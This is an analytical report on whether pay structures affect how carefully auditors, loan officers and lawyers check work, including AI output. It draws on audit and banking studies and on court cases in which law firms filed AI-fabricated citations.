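The closest evidence on whether partners' pay affects how carefully they check work comes from auditing. Audit quality at German firms tends to be lower where partners share profits in small groups and where more of their pay is variable. Experiments support this finding, but less clearly. When Dutch firms introduced clawbacks, partners responded mainly by avoiding risky clients, and there was little sign that their audits improved. None of these studies measured AI use.

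### Why researchers can study audits

An auditor tests a company's accounts and gives a formal opinion on whether outsiders can rely on them. A partner signs the opinion but depends on junior staff for much of the testing, as Marsh depends on a junior to check the AI tool's memo.

To study how pay affects audits, researchers need to know how firms pay their partners. Laws in the EU, Australia and Korea require audit firms to publish transparency reports, which generally cover partner pay, according to PwC's *Transparency Reporting*. The EU rule, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, requires firms that audit "public-interest entities" (such as listed companies and banks) to publish a report within four months of the end of each financial year. Researchers who study law firms mostly have to rely on partners to volunteer their own pay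 figures.

Audit quality is harder to observe. *Performance evaluations in audit firms* points out that audits are credence goods, economists' term for goods whose quality is difficult or very expensive to judge even after delivery. Researchers therefore look for signs of poor auditing in companies' published accounts.

One common measure is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it took in, and the abnormal part is what a statistical model can't explain. A company that reports a profit of €10 million but took in €6 million in cash has accruals of €4 million. If similar companies would have accruals of €2.5 million, the other €1.5 million is abnormal. Managers may have inflated the profit and the auditor may have let them, or the company may have had an unusual year. Researchers also look at how often companies just reach their profit targets,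 which can suggest that managers adjusted the figures. *The Effect of Auditor Style on Reporting Quality*, a study of listed German companies, uses both measures.

These measures describe the client's accounts rather than the auditor's work, so most careless auditing doesn't show up in them. Suppose 5% of draft accounts contain a serious error, and careful auditors catch 80% of these errors while careless ones catch 50%. Then 1% of the careful auditors' clients and 2.5% of the careless auditors' clients publish accounts containing a serious error. The careless auditors miss two and a half times as many errors, but 97.5% of their clients still publish accounts without one. Researchers would need about 1,200 audits of each kind to detect the difference reliably, even if they knew which accounts were wrong.

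### Pay and audit quality at German firms

The main study of actual pay policies is *Are Audit Firms' Compensation Policies Associated with Audit Quality?* by Ernstberger, Koch and colleagues (2020). Using the detailed disclosures that German audit firms had to make, they compared two features of partners' pay, the ratio of variable to fixed pay and the size of the profit pool, with common measures of audit quality.

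Ernstberger and colleagues found that audit quality was lower at firms with small profit pools and at firms with a high share of variable pay. They also found some evidence that quality was most at risk at firms with both.

A made-up example shows why. Every partner at a firm brings in €1 million in fees a year and earns €500,000. One partner insists that a client correct its accounts, and the client leaves. The client paid €400,000 a year in fees, of which €200,000 was profit.

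| How partners divide the profit | Partner's loss in a pool of 10 | Partner's loss in a pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it equally | €20,000 | €1,000 |
| Half equally, half according to each partner's fees | €110,000 | €100,500 |

A partner who loses the client bears more of the lost profit in a small pool. With variable pay, the partner also gets a smaller share of what remains, because they now bring in less than the others. Here, variable pay costs the partner far more than a small pool does, but only because the variable half follows fees. If it followed the quality of each partner's audits, losing the client would cost the partner much less. Consistent with this, German firms that also judged individual partners on measures other than profit had less of a quality problem with small pools and high variable pay.

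In Germany, audit quality was higher in large pools. This counts against the free-riding argument, since quality should be lower in large pools if partners are careless because their colleagues share the cost of mistakes. At least in auditing, the temptation to keep a profitable client seems to matter more than the temptation to leave the checking to others.

Both associations were stronger at medium-sized audit firms. Ernstberger and colleagues suggest that these firms are too large for partners to watch each other effectively, but too small to have sophisticated central monitoring. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not measure it. If it is right, pay matters most where partners are monitored least. *Adverse Compensation Incentives for Auditors* (2020), a summary from TUM School of Management, where two of the authors worked, advises firms that increase variable pay to strengthen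 their quality controls at the same time.

### Careful firms may choose different pay

The German results don't prove that pay causes poor audits, because firms choose how to pay their partners. A firm full of cautious people may prefer to share profits widely.

Suppose half of all firms are careful and make serious mistakes in 5% of audits, while the other half are careless and make them in 10%. Pay does not affect the mistake rate of either group. But 80% of the careful firms choose a large profit pool, compared with 40% of the careless ones. Firms with large pools will make serious mistakes in about 6.7% of audits, and firms with small pools in about 8.8%. A researcher who compared the two could easily conclude that small pools reduce quality.

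Firm size also complicates the comparison. In Belgium, large and mid-sized audit firms tie partners' pay more closely to performance than small firms do. Large firms also have more staff, better training and different clients, so researchers have to separate the effect of pay from these differences. At Belgian firms of every size, partners' pay is closely related to commercial results such as fees, and professional measures play only a minor part. Professional measures count for slightly more at the larger firms, so a firm with more performance pay does not necessarily care less about quality.

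*The Effect of Auditor Style on Reporting Quality* found that the partner in charge of an audit also had a significant influence on its quality, beyond that of the firm and office. A firm-wide pay policy can't explain differences between partners who work under it, but it could affect which partners join the firm. A firm that bases pay on fees may attract people who are good at winning clients and less interested in checking accounts.

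### How far auditors give way to a client

Researchers can deal with selection by assigning pay schemes at random, but so far they have done this only with hypothetical pay. In *The effects of performance-based profit-sharing schemes and client pressure*, Das, Chong and colleagues (2025) asked 95 experienced US auditors to imagine they were the partner auditing an electronics company. The company had set aside $2 million to cover the lost value of obsolete inventory, but the audit team thought it should set aside $7 million. The higher amount would reduce the company's profit and might stop a merger.

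Das and colleagues told 50 of the auditors that their bonus depended on their local office's profits, and the other 45 that it depended on the whole firm's. About half of each group read that the client's finance chief had openly threatened to replace the audit firm. The rest read only that they had the impression this might happen. All the auditors then gave the lowest figure they would accept.

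| Average figure the auditors would accept | Implied threat | Open threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus from office profits | $5.02 million | $4.39 million |
| Bonus from firm-wide profits | $5.30 million | $5.05 million |

All four groups conceded some of the $5 million in dispute. Under an open threat, auditors paid from office profits conceded $2.61 million, compared with $1.95 million for those paid from firm-wide profits. Across both kinds of threat, the gap between the pay schemes averaged about $470,000. If pay had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in 25.

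Das and colleagues go further and conclude that firm-wide pay protects auditors against pressure from clients, but their data only weakly support this. The standard test of whether pay changed how auditors responded to pressure found no significant effect. A second test, designed around the pattern they expected, was significant, but its figures match those of a general test of whether the four groups differ at all. The groups could differ simply because office-based pay makes auditors more lenient under any kind of pressure.

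The pay schemes also didn't work as intended. Auditors with firm-wide bonuses were supposed to feel less dependent on the client than auditors with office bonuses. Nearly all of them understood which bonus they had, but when Das and colleagues asked how much it depended on this particular client, both groups averaged 3.38 out of 4. Das and colleagues attribute this to the bonus being imaginary, which is reasonable but leaves unclear why the two groups behaved differently. Only 11 of the 95 participants were actual partners.

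The experiment also tests only part of what makes a good audit. An auditor has to find an error and then insist that the client correct it. Here the audit team had already found the error, so the results concern how firmly auditors insist on a correction and don't show whether pay affects how hard they look for errors.

### Bonuses for better checking

Van Brenk, Majoor and Wright (2021) ran an earlier experiment with a much larger sample of 450 audit partners and managers, reported in *The effects of profit-sharing plans, client importance, and reinforcement sensitivity*. They varied the profit-sharing plan and the importance of the client, and measured how sensitive each auditor was to rewards and punishments. Audit quality was highest when profit shares depended on the firm's performance, the client was unimportant and the auditor was sensitive to both rewards and punishments. They conclude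 that changing the profit-sharing plan alone is not enough.

This is weaker evidence for the effect of pay than the German study. According to Das and colleagues, the ordinary test for a combined effect of profit sharing and client importance was not significant in this experiment either. Nyenrode's *Quality bonuses have a counterproductive effect for majority of auditors* (2017), an article about van Brenk's doctoral thesis, reports that fixed profit shares had an equally narrow benefit, improving decisions only when the client was small and the partner had the same sensitive personality. Partners can most easily afford to lose a small client, so fixed shares seem to help least when the pressure is greatest.

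Another experiment is closer to a lawyer's decision about how much more to check an AI draft. In *Evidence on the Effects of an Audit Quality Bonus*, Van Brenk and Majoor (2023) studied 420 auditors and offered some of them a bonus for high audit quality. The auditors considered a company whose accounts needed a €3 million adjustment, below the audit team's €4.8 million threshold. They then chose which of five extra audit procedures to carry out, and an expert panel scored their plans, according to AB magazine's *Bonuses for auditors questioned*.

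The bonus had no effect when auditors had a tight time budget that conflicted with auditing standards. When they had enough time, it improved the work of auditors with little drive to pursue goals but worsened the work of highly driven auditors. Van Brenk and Majoor had expected this from a psychological theory that outside rewards can undermine people's own motivation.

In Huang and colleagues' model of AI delegation, a reward for checking either increases effort or leaves it unchanged, but the experiment suggests that a reward can also reduce effort among conscientious people. Van Brenk thinks most Dutch auditors are already highly self-motivated, and he advises firms to focus less on pay. This matters in practice because the four largest accounting firms began offering bonuses for audit quality in 2015, according to International Accounting Bulletin. But a one-off experiment can't show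 what happens when a bonus affects someone's pay every year, or when it changes who wants to work at the firm.

### What Dutch firms did to partners' pay

Dutch firms provide better evidence on real penalties. After years of critical inspections and public debate, the Netherlands changed its law to require audit firms to align partners' incentives with audit quality. Bik, Bouwens, Knechel and Zou used internal policies and confidential records on individual partners to study how the eight largest firms responded between 2007 and 2017. *Restoring Trust* (2026), from Zou's university, NTU in Singapore, summarises their results.

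In 2007 some of the firms had no formal system for evaluating partners, and others described audit quality only in general terms. By 2017 all eight had more precise measures of quality and explicit penalties for poor work. Some deducted cash, and others cut the number of units that determine a partner's share of profit. Several barred partners who failed minimum quality standards from receiving a high overall rating. Some introduced clawbacks for failures discovered later.

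Under the new policies, partners with poor quality ratings became more likely to lose their jobs or be demoted. The link between one year's performance and that year's profit share also weakened, as firms put more weight on performance over several years. But a 2020 conference abstract on six of the Dutch firms, *Incentivizing Audit Partners Using Performance Measures*, reported that annual performance still explained a significant part of partners' profit shares over the same period.

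This study tracked partners' ratings, pay and careers, but it did not show that their audits improved. Quality may well have risen if firms got rid of their weakest auditors. But regulators were also paying closer attention during those years, so any improvement could have had other causes. An improvement would also have been difficult to measure. *Wetenschapstoets Wijzigingswet accountancysector*, a scientific review of a later Dutch audit bill, criticised the government for not making clear how to measure the improvement in quality it wanted.

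More recent evidence suggests that the penalties mainly enforce a minimum standard. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, reviewed pay at the six firms licensed to audit public-interest entities and published the results in *Quality as a source of an appropriate remuneration policy* (AFM, 2026). Under measures the Dutch accounting profession adopted in 2014, quality should determine most of an equity partner's variable profit share. The AFM found that it was often hard to tell whether it did, because firms spread their quality criteria over several categories without saying how much each one counted. Firms often treated quality as a "hygiene factor", meaning that partners had to meet the standard but gained little by exceeding it. A bad review of an audit file also sometimes took a long time to affect a partner's pay.

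Some of the same firms set clearer quality targets for people who aren't equity partners. In one example from the AFM, quality determines at least 60% of the bonus for directors and salaried partners. So the equity partners, who own the firm and have the most influence over how it treats quality, may have the vaguest quality targets.

### Clawbacks and risky clients

Dutch clawbacks have stricter terms than any other penalty described here. The firm holds back part of an equity partner's profit rights for six years, and the partner loses that part if they culpably sign a false opinion that harms society. Most of the six firms have such a scheme, but the AFM found they had rarely used it.

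In the doctoral thesis *Three essays on institutional conditions that enable audit quality*, Bosman (2024) studied what happened after firms introduced it. Partners took on fewer, less risky clients. They issued more modified opinions, which warn readers about a problem with the accounts, and at first they spent longer on their audits. But Bosman found little evidence that quality improved. Audit fees and partners' incomes rose, and clients switched to less competent auditors.

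Simple arithmetic may explain this response. Suppose a firm holds back €300,000, and skimping on one audit adds a 1 in 500 chance of losing it. The expected loss is €600, which would pay for only a few hours of extra testing. A partner can remove the risk much more cheaply by turning away a company that looks likely to collapse. That improves the partner's record, but the company still needs an auditor and may get a worse one.

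The extra hours are the most direct sign in this research that a change in pay led partners to do more checking, even if the effect was only temporary. The rise in modified opinions is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that partners found more problems or that they became more willing to issue a warning to protect themselves.

Bosman has since begun to study partners who are about to retire. In an interview with Quadackers (2026), *Tjibbe Bosman wil dat accountants durven te twijfelen*, Bosman said that in the early results, partners who expect a successor seem to become stricter with clients. The successor will presumably go through the file and see what the previous partner let pass. Critics suspect instead that retiring partners put less effort into their audits because they won't be around for the consequences, and these partners also have less future income to lose. If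 the final results agree with the early ones, the prospect of inspection by a colleague may affect how carefully partners work more than their remaining years of income do.

### From audits to AI output

The link between pay and client pressure applies only partly to checking AI output. A company's managers may want the auditor to overlook a problem, so a partner who finds it risks losing the client. But someone who hires a lawyer to advise on a contract wants to know about a notice clause the AI missed. Fear of losing clients should therefore make lawyers check AI output more carefully, at least where clients are likely to discover the mistakes. Consultants sometimes face the same pressure as auditors. For example, a chief executive who has already decided on a merger may not welcome hearing that an AI tool made up the market data supporting it.

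The effect of tight budgets probably carries over better to checking AI work. The bonus for audit quality made no difference when auditors lacked the time to do the work properly. A firm that uses AI to cut a 100-hour matter to 40 hours may create the same shortage of time, particularly on a fixed fee. If so, a bonus for verification would achieve little unless the firm also budgeted enough hours for it. This is an inference, since the experiment involved audit procedures and not AI drafts.

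Law firms would find penalties harder to copy. Dutch firms can penalise poor audits because they and their regulators review audit files, but nobody routinely reviews a law firm's private memos. Suppose a partner lets unchecked AI output through on 10% of matters. A firm that reviews two of the partner's matters a year has an 81% chance of finding nothing wrong, so the penalty would depend mostly on luck. If it reviews 20, the chance falls to about 12%. Law firms would therefore have to pay for many more reviews before they could fairly tie pay to how well partners check AI output.

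By analogy with the Dutch auditors, clawing back partners' past pay over AI errors could also lead them to avoid complicated matters, or stop using AI on them, instead of checking the output more carefully. That might be the right decision if the tool makes many mistakes, but clients would lose out if the tool, properly checked, did better work than a lawyer alone.

Firms could instead give the checking to people whose pay doesn't depend on the matter, in line with Holmström and Milgrom's argument about splitting jobs. Two findings from auditing suggest that this has limits. The German study of auditor style found that review partners, who look over a colleague's audit, had no consistent influence on its quality. Bosman and his supervisors compared auditors chosen by a subsidiary's managers with auditors assigned from outside. Their results suggest that assigned auditors can become too independent,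 because they know less about the client and have less access to evidence. A separate reviewer of AI output could have the same difficulty, especially one who sees the finished memo but not the client's documents.

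## What pay in banks does to the use and checking of models

Banks have used scoring models for decades to decide who gets a loan, and the staff who enter the data often earn more when they lend more. Studies of these staff show that a model doesn't remove the effect of pay if the people paid for volume control its inputs. There is also evidence that people check more when bad decisions cost them money, and that involving a second person with different incentives helps.

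Most of the people in these studies are employees, not partners. A loan officer earns a salary and perhaps a bonus, and usually loses nothing directly when a customer defaults. Equity partners share their firm's losses, so they should be less tempted to approve bad work, at least when few partners share the profits. The studies predate generative AI, so applying their findings to it takes some inference.

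### Re-entering data until the model approves

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank that gave its loan officers no formal discretion. An officer typed in a customer's details, and the system produced a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected any application rated worse than a set cut-off. Officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating.

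They had good reason to, because their bonus could reach 25% of their salary and depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan approved earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving its rating by one notch. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week.

In May 2009, one customer with debts of €23,000 applied to borrow €4,000. The system rated the application 12, one notch worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, which made no difference, and then cut the recorded debts to €10,000, which was enough. The officer next entered debts of €19,000, was rejected again, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The last four attempts took less than two minutes.

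Berg and his co-authors could see this because one little-used risk management system had saved every attempt, while the bank's other systems kept only the last. Officers generally didn't know about the risk management system. The data cover 242,011 applications handled by 5,634 officers between May 2008 and June 2010.

In January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis, but left officers' performance targets unchanged. The extra attempts then shifted to the new cut-off.

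| First rating | Result under the old and new cut-offs | Average attempts before 2009 | Average attempts from 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Passes both | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | Passes the old, fails the new | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 15 | Fails both | 3.23 | 2.73 |

Some of these extra attempts were probably honest corrections, since an officer has more reason to look for a typing error after a rejection. But loans corrected this way shouldn't default more often. Among loans that only just met the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. Under the old cut-off, the figures were 12.2% and 7.1%. For loans with clearly better ratings, the number of attempts made little difference to the default rate.

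Across all loans, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts went with a 12 to 16% higher default rate. Defaults were also more common when officers spent less time on each attempt, and when they lowered the debts or costs recorded for a customer. An officer could lower these by leaving something out, but needed documents to add income. The bank checked documents only for a random sample of loans, and only after making them.

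The study's main weakness is that every officer had the same kind of bonus, so it can't show what officers on a fixed salary would have done. It does show that officers responded to a cut-off that determined whether they got paid. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), found that manipulation was widespread and that weak performers did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimated that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

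A consultant who wants support for a recommendation could treat an AI tool the same way, by rewording the question or leaving out a document until the tool produces a favorable answer. Generative AI may make this easier, because the same question can produce different answers and nobody has to falsify anything. Suppose 10% of a tool's answers wrongly support a weak recommendation, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one favorable answer. A colleague who sees only that answer can't tell that it took five attempts, so a firm that wants to detect this has to save the discarded answers.

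### When the pay itself changes

In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a US bank that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. The origination rate rose by 31%, loan size by 15% and the default rate by 28%, which implies about 68% more bad loans for the same number of applications. The officers also gained more influence over which loans the bank approved, so the bank relied more on the judgement of people whose pay now depended on how much they lent.

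The officers' job may have changed along with their pay. In a 2016 revision, *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David say that officers in the same experiment went looking for customers. Customers found this way may be riskier than those who approach a bank themselves, so the rise in defaults can't be attributed solely to the effect of pay on checking.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper varied only how loan officers were paid and kept the job the same. They asked 206 Indian loan officers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge real applications for small-business loans that a lender had already processed. Each session had six files: four loans that customers had repaid, one that had gone bad and one application the lender had turned down. The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme for each session, and the officers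 made more than 14,000 decisions in total.

The basic scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 rupees for declining. A volume scheme paid officers for every approval. A stricter scheme paid more for good loans and fined officers for bad ones.

Officers approved 71% of applications under the basic scheme and about eight percentage points more under the volume scheme, including many more of the bad loans. Under the stricter scheme, they approved almost as many loans overall but were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad one. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, or about 3% of the median loan.

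The experiment also measured how much of each file the officers read. In sessions where officers had to pay 3 rupees for each section beyond the basic details, those under the stricter scheme viewed about one more section than those under the basic scheme. The overall average was four. Officers under the volume scheme didn't read measurably less than those under the basic scheme, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people check more when bad outcomes reduce their pay, but little evidence that volume pay makes them check less.

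Officers paid for volume gave applicants better credit-risk scores, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the detailed results. They did this even though they knew that the scores didn't affect their pay and that the staff running the experiment wouldn't review them. Cole and colleagues can't tell whether these officers noticed fewer problems, wanted their scores to match their approvals or persuaded themselves that the loans were safe.

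Law and consulting firms could have the same problem if they ask partners to record how reliable an AI draft was. Partners who earn more by using the draft might overrate it, and the firm's records would then make the tool look more reliable than it is.

The experiment's main weakness is that it involved small sums and put nobody's career at risk. Average payments were about one and a half times the median officer's hourly wage. Officers under the volume scheme still turned down about a fifth of applications, although approving everything would have paid them the most. This suggests that they cared about their reputation even in a laboratory, and they would probably care more in a real bank.

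### A second person with different incentives

Many banks require both the loan officer and a risk manager to approve some loans. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, slides for a talk, Berg (2014) compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church, who argued against making someone a saint. The advocate knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives. Candidates rarely failed, because the advocate's presence alone made their supporters behave properly.

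Berg studied 75,000 retail mortgage applications from 2008 to 2011, comparing loans on either side of the thresholds at which the bank brought in a risk manager. Involving a risk manager cut default rates by more than half. This is more encouraging than the German finding that review partners had no consistent influence on audits. The results may differ because a review partner shares in the profit from the client, while the risk manager's incentives differ from the loan officer's. If so, a law firm would gain more from having AI output reviewed by someone outside the profit pool than by another partner who shares in it.

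The second person can also be a successor. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) found that loan officers at a commercial bank held back bad news that reflected poorly on them. When they expected a colleague to take over the borrower, their reports became more accurate and included more bad news, because admitting a problem did less harm to an officer's career than having a successor expose it. Bosman's early results on retiring auditors are consistent with this. Law firms could also rotate matters between partners, but partners who earn origination credit have a reason to resist.

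A second person can do little if nobody has to listen to them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether banks took fewer extreme risks when their risk managers had more standing. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. These companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007.

They scored each bank on six questions:

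- Does it have a chief risk officer?
- Is that person an executive officer?
- Is that person among the bank's five best-paid executives?
- How does their pay compare with the chief executive's?
- Does the board's risk committee include an independent director with experience in finance?
- Does the committee meet more often than average?

The typical bank's share price fell by an average of 4.7% on its worst 5% of trading days. Banks whose score was one standard deviation higher had falls that were 5.4 to 13.2% smaller, or about 4.4% to 4.1%. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

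A cautious culture may lead a bank both to take fewer risks and to give its risk managers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some sign of this: banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian crisis still had weaker risk management in the following decade. But the largest estimate, 13.2%, comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in culture. A bank that became more cautious might still have reduced its risks and strengthened its risk managers at the same time, though further statistical tests suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

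The study provides less evidence about pay than its index suggests. Banks have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives. The chief risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of the observations, and Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate the officer's pay for most of the rest. In a smaller sample, they found no link between extreme losses and how strongly the chief executive's pay depended on the share price or its volatility. They cite more direct evidence from Keys and colleagues, who found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the total paid to top executives.

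### What US regulators expect banks to check

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes three parts of validation: examining a model's design and assumptions, comparing its output with actual outcomes, and continuing to monitor it as customers and markets change. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but may use it before then for an urgent business need if it adds other controls.

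The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. Under the guidance, banks should watch for conflicts between the incentives of the people who build models and those who validate them. But they don't have to put validators in a separate department, because the regulators think the rigour of the review matters more than how the bank is organised.

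Validating the scoring formula wouldn't have been enough at the European bank, because the formula may have worked well with honestly entered data. Comparing ratings with defaults could have shown that loans with many scoring attempts defaulted unusually often, but only if the validators had the log of discarded attempts. The regulators warn that even a sound model is risky if people misuse it.

Banks should also understand and monitor models they buy, even if the vendor won't reveal the code or data. Law firms often can't see the code or data behind the AI tools they buy either, but they could still test a tool on past matters whose correct answers they know.

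The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide on suitable controls for these themselves. A machine-learning model that scores a loan application is therefore covered, but a chatbot that drafts the memo recommending the loan isn't. An opinion article in American Banker is critical of leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI on their own. The regulators have committed to asking for information about AI models, according to the consultancy Protiviti, so they may add to the guidance.

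### Making bankers wait for their bonuses

Banks can also change when they pay people. With a deferred bonus, the bank awards the money now but pays it later, and can cancel the unpaid part if the work turns out badly. That is easier than clawing back a bonus already paid, because the person may have spent the money or left.

Deferring pay can weaken the incentive to check, because people care less about money they will receive later. In the Indian experiment, when the researchers paid officers immediately, those under the stricter scheme bought about 1.2 more sections of each file than those under the basic scheme. When the same payments came 90 days later, they bought about half a section fewer than those under the basic scheme. However, officers on volume pay approved more profitable loans when they had to wait for the money.

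But the experiment leaves out the main reason for deferring pay, which is that a real bank has to wait to find out which loans go bad. The researchers already knew which loans in the experiment had gone bad.

They also tried something close to a clawback. Officers received 200 rupees at the start of a session, about an hour and a half's wages for the median officer, and could lose it through bad decisions. These officers read slightly more and lent slightly more cautiously, but neither difference was statistically significant. Larger clawbacks might work better, since the sum was tiny compared with a senior banker's bonus. However, Dutch audit partners with far more at stake mainly avoided risky clients.

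The UK has recently shortened its waiting periods for bankers' bonuses. Some senior managers used to wait up to seven years for part of their bonus and then had to keep it for another six to twelve months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, first proposed five years for these managers and four for other staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risks, according to the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025).

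The final rules set a minimum of four years for both groups, according to a summary by A&O Shearman. Senior managers can also receive their bonuses in instalments from the award, instead of only after three years. The rules took effect on 16 October 2025 and became mandatory for most banks' 2026 bonus year. Banks could apply some changes earlier, including to unpaid bonuses from previous years.

Suppose a bank defers £400,000 of a senior manager's bonus and pays it in equal annual instalments. The table shows how much the bank could still cancel when a failure was discovered.

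| Failure comes to light after | Unpaid under the seven-year rule | Unpaid under the four-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | £400,000 | £200,000 |
| 4.5 years | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6.5 years | £80,000 | £0 |

When a bank defers pay for a shorter time, it has less deferred pay to cancel, but the manager may care more about each pound at risk. For someone who discounts future money by 20% a year, £100,000 is worth about £28,000 today if it arrives in seven years and £48,000 if it arrives in four.

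The regulators also strongly encourage banks to link bonuses to failures in risk management. The deferral rules apply to people according to their role, so a bank in Britain could presumably cut a senior manager's unpaid bonus over a failure that involved generative AI, even if no one has written validation rules for the tool.

How long pay should be deferred depends on how quickly mistakes come to light. More than 90% of the defaults in the Indian lender's data occurred within five months, so even a short wait would have revealed most of them. Legal mistakes can take much longer to surface. A notice clause that an AI tool missed may cause no trouble until the client tries to end the contract years later. By then, a firm that defers pay for four years might have no deferred pay left to cancel.

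## Where checks on AI output have failed inside firms

In most of the best-documented failures, a senior lawyer had approved false AI text or put their name to it. Court papers show who saw the text and what they didn't check, but not how the firm paid its partners, and rarely how it charged the client. The papers make some explanations more plausible than others, but they can't establish whether pay was the cause.

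### A rule that nobody at Pinsent Masons looked up

The fullest record comes from Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, because it gave a London court 59 pages of a junior solicitor's conversations with the firm's AI tool. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), the judge used them to reconstruct what happened almost minute by minute.

The firm had asked the court to move an insolvency practitioner's cases to new office-holders and to release him from liability. On 20 March 2026 the judge asked what power the court had to release a liquidator. The junior asked the tool, which produced the text of a rule granting that power. The real rule with that number covers only who may apply. The tool's answer included a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website.

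The junior sent the quotation to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed the junior had found something she had missed. Shortly after noon on 30 March, the junior sent her and the supervising partner a draft letter. The partner replied at 1:10 pm that it looked "good to go". The senior associate gave it a cursory review because the partner had already checked it, and approved it at 2:10 pm.

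At 2:27 the junior asked the tool again for the exact wording. Over the next 15 minutes the tool repeatedly recommended checking the rule, which would take a few minutes. The junior removed the quotation marks and sent the letter at 2:51.

Three lawyers had read the letter, and apparently none had looked up the rule. A second review adds little if the reviewer relies on the first. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both, compared with 20% if the second reviewer approves whatever the first approved.

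The judge found the error by looking up the rule. Nobody opposed the application, so no other lawyer had a reason to check. When the court asked for an explanation, the junior used the tool to draft a second letter, which presented the invented text as a summary of real rules. The senior associate approved that letter too, without referring it to the partner.

Pinsent Masons paid its clients' extra costs and reported itself to the solicitors' regulator. The judge publicly admonished the firm and the two senior lawyers, but accepted that neither had meant to mislead the court. An honest explanation and apology might have ended the matter, with the firm covering its clients' costs for the first letter.

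Neither the fee arrangement nor the partner's pay is known. But at the $600 an hour used in earlier examples, the missing check would have cost $50 for five minutes of an associate's time, and a partner who gets 20% of collections would have given up $10. It seems unlikely that anyone would risk misleading a judge to save $10. Pay could still have mattered indirectly, for example by affecting how many matters the partner supervised at once.

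### Sullivan & Cromwell's second review

At the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, false citations got past a review meant to catch them. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of companies in the Prince group. Nine days later it admitted in a letter to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), that the motion contained AI-generated errors, which the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found.

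Sullivan & Cromwell already required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and it tracked whether they had. Lawyers were taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". Those who prepared the motion didn't follow the firm's AI policy, and its separate review of legal citations missed the errors.

The letter lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion and to 21 paragraphs in five other documents from the same case. The firm doesn't attribute the errors in those other documents to AI. Many are wrong paragraph numbers, but some are wrong titles for reports by the UN and Amnesty International. Some of the motion's errors also appear to be human. The citation review was therefore missing ordinary mistakes as well as fabrications, and a firm that relies on such a review to catch AI errors may be overestimating it.

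Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring practice, signed the letter and took responsibility, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026). He didn't identify who had used the AI or who had reviewed the citations. The cost of the error, the fee arrangement and the pay of the people involved are also unknown.

### A case outside the lawyer's field

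Gordon Rees, a US law firm, had no second reviewer on the filing that got it into trouble. Its lawyer Cassie Preston represented a company that wanted a bankrupt Alabama hospital to pay its bills. After the judge rejected her arguments, she asked him to reconsider in a motion that contained invented quotations and citations. The hospital and its lender both pointed out the errors, and the judge found problems on his own. Preston then filed two more documents with further errors, and one of them attributed an invented quotation from before to a different case.

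The US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025) records Preston's explanation that she had taken the case to help a close friend, had little experience of bankruptcy and no time to learn, and was going through serious personal difficulties. She first told the judge that nobody had used generative AI, but later admitted she had known this was false.

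The firm had bankruptcy specialists, but Preston didn't consult them, and no formal policy governed when lawyers should pass on work outside their field. This resembles the consultants' complaint that partners hoard clients to keep origination credit. But Preston was a senior counsel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025), and she said she acted out of friendship. Whether she would have earned credit for the client is unknown.

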